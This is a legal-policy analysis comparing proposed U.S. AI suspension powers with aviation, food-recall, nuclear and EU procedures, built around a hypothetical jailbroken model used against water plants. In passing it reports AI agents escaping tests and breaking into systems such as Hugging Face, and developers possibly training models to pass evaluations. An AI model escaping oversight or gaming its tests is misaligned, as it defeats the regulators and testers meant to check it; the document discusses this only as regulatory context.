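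In the water-plant case, the company should probably wait until its fix works before applying. If the Secretary refuses an application made with a half-finished fix, she can summarily reject another that isn't substantially based on new facts. A completed fix should count as a new fact, but the company would have lost time and perhaps some credibility.

The Secretary faces no penalty for missing the 14-day deadline to answer, and the order isn't automatically lifted. While the order is still provisional, the company apparently can't ask a court to lift it. Congress could make the order lapse if the Secretary misses the deadline. But a late answer would then lift the order even if the model is dangerous, so a milder rule might let the company go straight to court.

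The gap is larger for renewals, because the bill provides a hearing only for provisional orders. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, after making a new finding on the facts at that time. If the Secretary renewed the water-plant order because of tests run in August, the company would have no right to a hearing on those tests or to see the underlying data before the renewal took effect. It could apply for rescission or sue, but only after the Secretary had decided. Each renewal should have its own hearing, held before the old order expires.

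### Other clocks

The AI Kill Switch Act would be much faster at the start. Under the U.S. House text, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is denied. This prevents indefinite delay, but it also lets the Secretary refuse without giving reasons. The bill doesn't require a hearing or assign a burden of proof.

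The company could then go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, and the bill doesn't require it to ask for reconsideration first. Judges often treat an order as not yet final while a company's request for reconsideration is pending, so a company that wants a quick ruling might skip the request. The court would keep its ordinary power to stay the order. The bill doesn't specify a standard of review, so the "arbitrary and capricious" test would probably apply. An appeals court doesn't hear witnesses, and a one-page order issued overnight would give it very little to examine.

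The greater danger comes later, because the bill sets no expiry date for an order and gives the company no procedure for having an old one lifted. The company must petition the appeals court within 60 days of the order. If it finished its fix on day 61, it would be too late to petition and would have to rely on the department's goodwill or persuade a judge to review a new refusal to lift the order under general administrative law. Making orders expire after 30 days and giving companies the right to apply to have them lifted would solve this without slowing the first response.

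The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days "unless renewed with new evidence". The time limit is sensible, but requiring new evidence could backfire. If the water-plant company did nothing for a month, the jailbreak would still work, but the order would end if there was no new evidence. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem by requiring a finding on current facts. Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring a fresh test of the model before each renewal, even if the test only confirms the old result.

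Under Anthropic's draft bill, the process would start in court. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's federal affairs lead, as wanting the court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can when a workplace poses an urgent danger. Under the workplace safety law, a judge can order the danger stopped for up to five days without first hearing from the employer.

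Critics told Cimino that the draft puts too heavy a burden of proof on the Commerce Department. He answered that courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government never uses the power. He also said that the draft doesn't replace the government's export controls. If so, a Secretary who expected to lose in court could instead send another letter like the one in June, and the draft's procedure would protect nobody. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause handles this better.

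### The Fable 5 outage on each clock

Anthropic was under the Fable 5 controls for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and users got the model back on day 19. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) objected that the company had received no due process. Adam Gleave, who runs the research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that things felt "very ad hoc" (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026).

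The table applies each procedure's deadlines to those dates, although some of the proposals wouldn't have allowed the order. It assumes that Anthropic requested a FRONTIER Act hearing on the first day and used its full 48 hours under the Kill Switch Act.

| Procedure | Deadline for the official's answer | Expiry without renewal or a final order | First look by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used | None | None | A customer sued on 23 June, but no judge ruled |
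| FRONTIER Act | 12 July | 19 July at the latest | None, because the order ended first |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 19 June | None | Possibly within days, on a request for a stay |
| Anthropic's draft | Not needed | Set by the judge | Before the model went offline |
| Atlantic Council's proposal | Left to Congress | 12 July | Left to Congress |

Under the FRONTIER Act, if Anthropic had applied on Monday 15 June to have the controls rescinded, the Secretary would have owed it a written decision by 29 June, the day before the controls actually ended. Anthropic would also have known from the start what it had to fix. Both would have been improvements on what happened, but they would have come from the same department.

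If the department had kept the order in place, Anthropic might have had to wait until 19 July to sue, and the judge would then have had until 29 July to set a schedule. A company losing money every day will usually settle or finish a repair before then. Courts would therefore matter mainly in long disputes, and the public would rarely learn whether short orders had been justified.

### A judge before or after

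The argument for going to a judge before a shutdown is that a wrongful one can do permanent damage within days, and that an official who has to convince a judge will prepare the evidence more carefully. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock as saying that even someone who takes safety seriously might want a weaker shutdown power if they didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

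thezvi argues for taking the model down first and arguing later. Workplace and chemical hazards involve ordinary amounts of danger, on this view, whereas a mistake with a frontier model could be impossible to undo. In the water-plant case, the company can eventually win back customers, but nobody can revive people the attackers have poisoned.

How long each step takes may matter more than which comes first. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all orders are mistakes, that a suspension costs $5 million a day, and that a dangerous model has a 1% chance each day of causing $1 billion in harm. The table also assumes that the judge always rules correctly.

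| Procedure | Loss if the order is a mistake | Expected harm if the danger is real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order first, judge on day 40 | $200 million | None | $100 million |
| Judge first, after 30 days | None | About $260 million | About $130 million |
| Judge first, after 2 days | None | About $20 million | About $10 million |
| Order first, judge on day 3 | $15 million | None | $7.5 million |

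Both sequences work tolerably well if the judge acts within days and badly if the judge takes a month. But if the possible harm is $20 billion instead of $1 billion, even a two-day wait costs about $200 million on average, while the figures for acting first don't change. That favours letting the official act first when the possible harm is greatest, provided a judge reviews the order almost immediately.

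Anthropic similarly suggested in its June policy framework that, for imminent catastrophic risks, an agency might impose a provisional remedy that would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. The published accounts of its October draft mention only the route through a judge.

The Constitution generally permits officials to act before holding a hearing if one follows promptly. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine without a prior hearing. Under that law, a mine operator who asked for temporary relief had to receive an answer within five days and could challenge a refusal in court. The FRONTIER Act's 30-day hearing, without court review, is a much weaker safeguard.

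Congress could keep most of the FRONTIER Act's calendar and add an early court review. A provisional order would take effect at once but lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it. At that stage, the judge would ask only whether credible evidence showed a serious danger that the company couldn't fix in time. Few judges would reject an urgent security warning within a week, so many weak orders would probably survive, but one that states no facts should not. If a judge did reject an order, the Secretary could ask the appeals court to restore it that day. To keep the model offline beyond day 45, the Secretary should have to prove that the danger is more likely real than not, because both sides will have had time to run proper tests by then.

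## What older emergency safety powers show

American officials can already ground an aircraft, stop the sale of a food or shut down a nuclear reactor before holding a hearing. Unlike any AI bill, these powers have been tested in real emergencies, and their history includes both hasty orders and fatal delays.

### Aviation

Under 49 U.S.C. 44709, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend the certificate of a pilot, an airline or a manufacturer when safety requires it. An appeal normally pauses the suspension unless the FAA declares an emergency. The certificate holder can then ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the separate agency that investigates crashes, to decide whether the emergency exists. According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, the holder has two days to ask, the board rules within five days, and the hearing on the suspension itself must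 finish within 30 days. According to the board's rules on FindLaw, it can't extend the two-day limit because the statute sets it.

Congress added the five-day review in 2000, after pilots complained that the FAA was declaring emergencies where none existed. If the board agrees with the pilot, the suspension doesn't apply during the appeal. The review is narrow, because the board's judges have generally assumed that the FAA's allegations are true and considered only whether they amount to an emergency. Still, someone outside the FAA checks its decision within a week, a safeguard that the FRONTIER Act lacks.

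A second power, in 49 U.S.C. 46105, lets the FAA's administrator respond to an air-safety emergency with an immediate order, "with or without notice". The NTSB doesn't review these orders, but another section of the U.S. Code gives anyone with a substantial interest 60 days to petition a federal appeals court.

The FAA regularly uses emergency orders against individuals, such as pilots who fail drug tests, but it rarely grounds a whole type of aircraft. It grounded the DC-10 for about five weeks in 1979 and the Boeing 787 for about three months in 2013, and in 2019 it used section 46105 to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

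### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. An automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault. In December its staff estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

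China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators the day after. On 12 March the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review gave no basis for grounding the aircraft. He grounded it on 13 March, citing new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking that linked the two crashes. Boeing recommended grounding it the same day.

The harmful delay in grounding the Boeing 737 MAX was the four months between its two crashes. During that time the FAA relied on a milder measure, a procedure that assumed pilots would recognise the fault and respond correctly within seconds. The Ethiopian crew in the second crash tried the procedure and still lost control. Critics concentrated on the three days the FAA then took to ground the plane, by which time most of the world had already done so, but no MAX crashed in those three days.

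An order that leaves the water-plant model online behind a new filter rests on a similar assumption, that the filter will work against attackers trying to defeat it. A narrow order may still be the right choice, but it should set an early date for testing whether the restriction works.

The FAA lifted the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. Airlines had to install software that compared readings from two sensors and limited how often the system could push the nose down. They also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors, fly each aircraft without passengers and train pilots in a simulator. FAA inspectors, not Boeing's employees, would certify each new MAX before delivery. The FAA had published the main technical requirements for comment in August, so Boeing, the airlines and the public could see what the aircraft needed to fly again.

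Nobody could have written that list in March 2019, when investigators were still working out what had happened. The FRONTIER Act requires criteria for lifting an order from the first day, so a Secretary in that position would have to guess at them. The bill could let the Secretary revise the criteria, with written reasons, when new evidence requires it.

The grounding had no expiry date. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, keeping the MAX out of service that long would have required a provisional order, a final order and six renewals, with new findings at each renewal. This would have meant a lot of paperwork to keep grounding an aircraft that plainly wasn't ready, but it would have forced the FAA to justify the grounding every three months.

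### Food recalls

Until 2011 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could request recalls of most foods but couldn't order them. Congress then gave it that power in 21 U.S.C. 350l, subject to two conditions. There must be a reasonable probability that a food is contaminated or unlawfully labelled and will cause serious illness or death. The company must also have had a chance to stop selling the food and recall it voluntarily, and not done so.

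Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the first order can only make the company stop distributing the food and tell others in the supply chain to stop. The company must have the chance of an informal hearing within two days. The government must wait until after that to order a recall of food already sold, which is much harder to reverse. The hearing is meant to protect companies' due process rights, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014), although the agency that issued the order also conducts the hearing.

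Congress gave the power to order a recall to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who may delegate it only to the FDA's Commissioner. A district inspector therefore can't order one, even when laboratory results are alarming. This makes one senior person answerable for each order, but it could delay a recall if the Commissioner were hard to reach. A statute that copied this rule for AI should say who acts in the official's absence.

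The FDA issued its first mandatory recall order in April 2018, more than seven years after Congress created the power, and orders have remained rare. The agency had found salmonella in herbal kratom products sold by Triangle Pharmanaturals of Las Vegas. The company didn't cooperate, and the FDA ordered a recall within days of offering a voluntary one. In two 2013 cases, involving pet treats and a dietary supplement linked to liver damage, formal notice from the FDA led the companies to recall their products.

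Most companies have good reasons to agree before the FDA orders them to. Refusing brings bad publicity and makes lawsuits from sick customers more expensive, and the FDA can also seize food or suspend a factory's registration. So a power can work well even if officials almost never use it.

But the small number of orders may also mean that negotiations took a long time. The health department's inspector general examined 30 food recalls and reported in 2017 that companies had begun them an average of 57 days after the FDA learned of the danger. That would be far too long for the water-plant company to decide whether to block a working attack. The food law lets the Secretary set the deadline for voluntary action, but an AI statute that offers a voluntary stage should itself set a deadline of hours or days.

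For food recalls, the Secretary must also report to Congress each year how many companies received a formal chance to recall a food, how many refused, and how many then received orders. The report must describe any case in which no test confirmed the contamination. *The Frontier Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, requires reports at least twice a year on orders, hearings and lawsuits, but not on warnings that led a developer to fix a problem without an order. Without figures on those warnings, Congress couldn't tell whether a Secretary who issued few orders had resolved problems through warnings or had done nothing.

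### Nuclear orders and "adequate evidence"

Since 1962, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been able to make orders effective immediately. Under eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, it can do so if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. The recipient can demand a full hearing and can separately ask a presiding officer to lift the order in the meantime. NRC staff have five days to respond. The officer generally decides within 15 days, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), and the order stays in force until then.

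At this early stage, the staff must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The NRC's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), a proposal that led to the present procedure, compared this test to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. Under the proposal, a sworn statement from an NRC official could be enough, even if the official had no first-hand knowledge of the facts. The presiding officer would not weigh the company's evidence against the staff's and would draw every inference in the staff's favour. In 2005, a licensing board stated the test a little more strictly, requiring "reliable, probative, and substantial" evidence, but the staff still did not have to show that the allegation was more likely true than not.

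The FRONTIER Act uses the same two words for its hearing on a provisional order. The NRC based its test partly on the one for suspending government contractors, and vLex's *Mandatory recall authority* shows that Congress used the phrase again for hearings on cosmetics recalls. A court would probably start from this established meaning.

But in nuclear law, the phrase is used only to decide whether an order applies while the case continues. At the full hearing, the staff must show that their case is more likely right than wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a final order can follow without a second hearing.

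A developer could argue that the words must mean more in the FRONTIER Act because the bill entitles the developer to all the information the Secretary relied on, whereas the NRC's rule allows no discovery when a company challenges an order's immediate effect. Handing over that evidence would serve little purpose if nobody weighed the developer's answer. The argument is sensible, but a judge might well prefer the established meaning, and the bill sets no higher standard of proof for a final order.

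The NRC's procedure also has an advantage for companies. If the presiding officer upholds an order's immediate effect, that decision counts as final agency action, so the company can take it to court without waiting for the full hearing. But if the officer rules against the order, it stays in force until the Commission has considered the matter.

### How rarely the NRC uses orders, and one it held back

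The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* counts 73 "escalated enforcement actions" in 2024, five of which were orders. None of the five orders suspended a licence. Three confirmed settlements with companies, one barred a person from nuclear work and one imposed a fine. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 actions in 2025, 56 of them notices of violation without a fine.

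The settlements are a better model for bargaining than the talks that ended the Fable 5 shutdown. After a shipping cask carried a badly contaminated part out of a shielded room, the medical-isotope company Curium negotiated changes to its safety procedures through a mediator. The NRC put those changes into an order in June 2024 and dropped the fine. A company that agrees to such an order gives up its right to a hearing and its right to go to court, but its promises are in a formal document that the agency can enforce.

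The NRC has also held back an order it probably should have issued. In 2001, after inspectors found cracked tubes in the lid of a reactor at one plant, the agency asked similar plants to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they were safe. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until its refuelling stop at the end of March.

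NRC staff drafted an order and marked it effective immediately (*Order Modifying License*, 2001). But an internal memo (NRC, 2001) said that a voluntary commitment to shut down by the December deadline would make the order unnecessary. The agency then accepted a mid-February date instead. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the steel of the reactor's lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

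GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant and had instead used its rules for licence changes. The NRC underestimated the risk, yet even its estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted. It took more than a year to explain its decision. The NRC's inspector general blamed the delay in shutting the plant largely on staff concern about FirstEnergy's finances, and the agency's chairman sharply criticised the inspector general's report, according to ENR. The NRC also complained in a 2004 letter to GAO that the audit's draft lacked balance (NRC), and it rejected GAO's recommendation to write guidance for shutdown decisions.

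The NRC compromised even though it had the legal power to act, a written order and a risk estimate above its own limit. Giving the Commerce Secretary a similar power over AI wouldn't ensure that the Secretary used it. With published guidance on when to act, an official would at least have to explain a decision to wait.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Aviation | Food | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
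| Trigger | An emergency affecting air safety | A probable risk of serious illness or death, and a company that won't act | An urgent threat to health, safety or the public interest, or a wilful violation |
| Who decides | The FAA's administrator | The health secretary or the FDA's Commissioner | The NRC or its staff |
| First review | NTSB rules on the emergency within 5 days, for certificates; an appeals court, for section 46105 orders | FDA hearing within 2 days | Presiding officer, generally within 15 days |
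| Record of use | Regular against individuals, rare against aircraft types | First order after seven years | Five orders of any kind in 2024 |

The comparison holds best for how officials and companies behave. Officials hesitate to stop something that many people depend on, especially when the company behind it has a good reputation. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" and so inspected Davis-Besse less. Companies often give way once they believe an order is coming, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6.

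The comparison with food law is weaker on testing. A laboratory can grow salmonella from a bag of kratom, and another laboratory can repeat the test on the same batch. Food law requires federal or accredited laboratories to do much of this testing and to send the results directly to the FDA. Tests of AI models are less reliable and have no comparable system. However, food law lets the Secretary waive accreditation for a proven new method in an emergency. An AI statute would need that exception constantly because testing methods change so fast.

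Regulators in the older fields can also identify what they are stopping. An aircraft has a serial number and a packet of food has a batch code, so an inspector can check whether a particular aircraft has been repaired or a particular packet withdrawn. An AI model is harder to identify because its developer can change its safeguards quickly and the same underlying model can appear in several products, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A food recall notice must, where practicable, identify similar products that are safe, and an order against an AI model should do the same.

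A developer can switch off a hosted model in an evening, but a food company recalling a product has to find packets in thousands of kitchens. Recalling an open-weight model is more like recalling food, because users already have copies. But people throw away contaminated food to avoid getting ill, while someone who downloaded a model to attack water plants would want to keep it.

The FAA could estimate future MAX crashes because airlines keep records of flights and failures, and the NRC had decades of reactor data. AI developers replace their models within months, so last year's incidents are less useful for estimating this year's risk. An official would have to rely more on expert judgment and should expect to be wrong more often. That is a reason to prefer short orders that the official must reconsider, even though the FAA managed without an expiry date.

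Airlines and nuclear reactor operators need a licence, and a regulator can act when they breach its conditions, without proof that a disaster is close. Most foods need no approval before sale, and neither do AI models in the United States. Although food is less like AI than aircraft or reactors are, food law is therefore the closest legal precedent for an AI suspension power.

Specialist staff are the hardest advantage to copy quickly. The NRC keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant, supported by technical experts. But the inspectors at Davis-Besse who saw clogged air monitors and acid deposits on the reactor's lid didn't recognise what they meant, and didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have understood. Outside evaluators now working inside AI companies could make the same mistake, and they have much less experience to guide them. They would need direct contact with government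 specialists, and permission to report something odd before they can prove it is dangerous.

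## Powers already in force in Europe and Asia

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to press a developer to fix an AI model, restrict it or take it off the market in all 27 member countries. By early December it had asked many questions but had not restricted any models. Italy's privacy authority made the quickest suspensions in Europe, using a law that wasn't written for AI. South Korea and China also have their own powers.

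### What the EU counts as a systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models (Future of Life Institute, *Article 93*). The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread through the products that other companies build on the models (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*).

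The water-plant jailbreak would easily fit the definition, which has no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to be close. The harm doesn't have to come from a single incident, so the damage from 200 small attacks would count together. The hospital model that gives fatal doses is a harder case, since a miscalculated dose isn't obviously the product of an advanced ability.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, whereas the American Under Secretary could only raise the US threshold.

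### From an alert to a recall

The Act provides for a scientific panel of outside experts, and the Commission says it has recruited 60 of them. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises AI models, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to vote for an alert, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The auditor in the example couldn't issue an alert, but could send the panel its report.

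The Commission can act without an alert, and it isn't required to act when it receives one. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, because the Secretary could ignore an IVO's referral. An alert is still harder to dismiss than a referral from one private firm, because dozens of scientists, none of them chosen by a developer, have voted for it.

The next step is usually a request for documents and information under Article 91. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The AI Office can test the model under Article 92 if the answers aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. For the tests, the office can use independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

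*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules the European Commission adopted in July, allows that access to include the model's weights, the servers that run it and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record the tests, so the developer can't learn the test questions and train its next model to pass. METR's access at Anthropic is narrower and depends on the company's consent.

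*Article 93* contains the power to intervene. The Commission may "request" that a developer:

- comply with the Act's basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

The article is oddly drafted, because it requires an evaluation before the mildest response to a dangerous model, such as a filter, but apparently not before the harshest, a withdrawal. A request for withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would argue that a withdrawal can't need less evidence than a filter, and EU judges would probably be sympathetic, because they apply a general principle of proportionality. Under that principle, an authority must choose the least burdensome of several suitable measures, a rule that the FRONTIER Act doesn't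 contain.

Under *Article 101*, a developer that ignores a request or refuses access for an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can also negotiate. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" before requesting a measure, and if the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. The promises must concern the systemic risk, which some of those Anthropic made to get Fable 5 back did not.

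### Who decides, and what the developer can say first

*Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power over developers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The office's specialists investigate, but they work for a political body. The Commission's 27 members, one from each member country, decide by majority vote, although they can let one commissioner decide routine matters. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, has been the Commission's main public representative in the AI cases.

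No national government can dismiss a commissioner, so the Commission is less exposed to one leader's grudge than an American cabinet secretary is. But most of the leading developers are American, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms. A commissioner worried about tariffs might hesitate to withdraw an American model even when the evidence is good.

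A developer's right to be heard depends on which measure the Commission plans to take. For measures such as a withdrawal, Article 94 of the Act applies the rights in an older EU regulation on product safety, which requires an authority to state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

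A fine requires a more elaborate procedure. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to answer in no more than 50 pages, plus annexes. The developer can also see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted documents, and they may not show them to the developer. This restricted access resembles the arrangement suggested above for classified evidence in the United States.

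The water-plant attacks might happen before any of this is finished. In an emergency, the July rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the Commission must find that the developer has, at first sight, broken the Act. Developers of systemic-risk models have a legal duty to assess and reduce those risks, so a working attack on water plants is some evidence of a breach, which makes the second condition easier to meet.

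This emergency power has an uncertain legal basis. The AI Act required the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in fines. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the EU's legislators had not granted. The Commission would reply that it can already request a withdrawal, and that the new rule only sets out how to do so quickly. The rule also sets no expiry date and, read literally, makes the power unavailable once formal proceedings open.

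### The EU courts

A developer can ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under the EU treaties, the developer has two months to sue, and suing doesn't suspend the decision. The General Court's president can suspend it, sometimes within days, if the developer shows that it has a plausible case and would suffer serious harm before the judgment, which often takes more than a year.

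An interim order can be challenged in court as soon as the Commission issues it, unlike a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. Whether a "request" under Article 93 can be challenged is slightly less certain, because EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects. A court would probably hear the case, though, because a developer that ignores the request can be fined.

The Court has the most freedom over fines, because Article 101 gives it "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase them according to its own view of the right amount. When reviewing a withdrawal order, it would check the facts, the law and the reasoning but leave the Commission considerable discretion on technical questions.

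### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. In July the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed other rules but not these powers. Rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices start in August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

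The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where the dialogues aren't sufficient. But it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it became able to, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It sent one set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In the other, it asked about security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

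On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thinks it was new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with actual incidents, in this case the summer's break-ins by AI agents, including the one at Hugging Face.

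The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about those break-ins. Virkkunen said in November that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Officials could demand a model's weights, but they sometimes relied on press reports to know when to do so.

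Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Those proceedings would raise the question, also a problem for the AI Kill Switch Act, of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. Some lawyers think the AI Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Bloomberg's sources described another theory, that the developers failed to assess risks properly during internal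 research.

The official's reading makes practical sense, since a break-in harms its victim whether or not the model was for sale. But it fits the text less well for OpenAI's unreleased research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. A withdrawal also would not have helped with the research model, because it was not on the market.

Staff shortages may limit the Commission more than the law does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

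### AI systems and national authorities

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a finished product such as a chatbot or a program that checks prescriptions. For most systems, national authorities act first. Under Article 79 of the 2024 text, an authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

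The authority must then notify the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must take appropriate action too. If one does, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide whether to uphold the measure. It then applies across the EU if upheld and must end if rejected.

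Article 80 covers systems that a company has wrongly classed as low-risk. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that obey every rule but are still dangerous. The authority can make the company remove the danger, and the Commission again reviews the decision. A drafter could copy this article almost word for word to cover cases like that of the water-plant company, which filed its reports and broke no rule.

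The July amendments removed systems from this procedure when the same company develops both the model and the system. The AI Office alone now supervises these systems, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement (RGPD's *Article 75*). It would therefore supervise the water-plant company's own chatbot. If a different firm had built a hospital's prescription checker on the same model, the national authority would deal with the checker and could ask the Commission to deal with the model.

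A national authority can act without persuading the other 26 EU countries, but the company may respond by blocking users only in that authority's country. A Commission decision covers the whole EU market, but no one else can make it if the Commission prefers to wait.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to suspend a major chatbot before the AI Act existed. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, lets a national authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently.

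On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did nothing to keep out children under 13. It added that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. The Garante published the order on 31 March, and OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

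The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an internal rule for urgent cases. Such an order loses its effect unless the authority's four-member board ratifies it at its next meeting, which must take place within 30 days. No American bill has a similar arrangement.

On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data and have errors corrected or deleted, choose a proper legal basis for training, and ask users their age. It had until the end of September to add a fuller age-verification system. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, after four weeks offline. It could return that quickly because OpenAI knew from the list what to build and the Garante allowed more time for the hardest part.

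The case lasted much longer than the suspension. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI appealed, and a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, nearly three years after the order. A company has 30 days to challenge such an order in an Italian court, or 60 if it is based abroad, and the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. OpenAI restored its product by meeting the regulator's conditions, much as Anthropic did by negotiating.

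The Garante gave DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, less time. On 28 January 2025 it asked the companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they kept it. They answered that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante called the reply entirely insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so anyone in Italy who had downloaded them could keep running the model.

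Such an order might be harder to repeat against OpenAI. In early 2023 the company had no base in the EU, so every national privacy authority could act on its own. It has since set up in Ireland, which makes the Irish authority its lead regulator. Under the GDPR, other authorities can now act alone only in urgent cases, and for no more than three months.

Both orders show that officials can remove a chatbot within days, but neither was based on a finding that the model was dangerous. A privacy authority checks whether the company had a lawful reason to use people's data and told them about it, so even a harmless poetry model could fail. If the developer of the water-plant model had good privacy notices and a lawful basis for its training data, the Garante would have no ground to act on the jailbreak.

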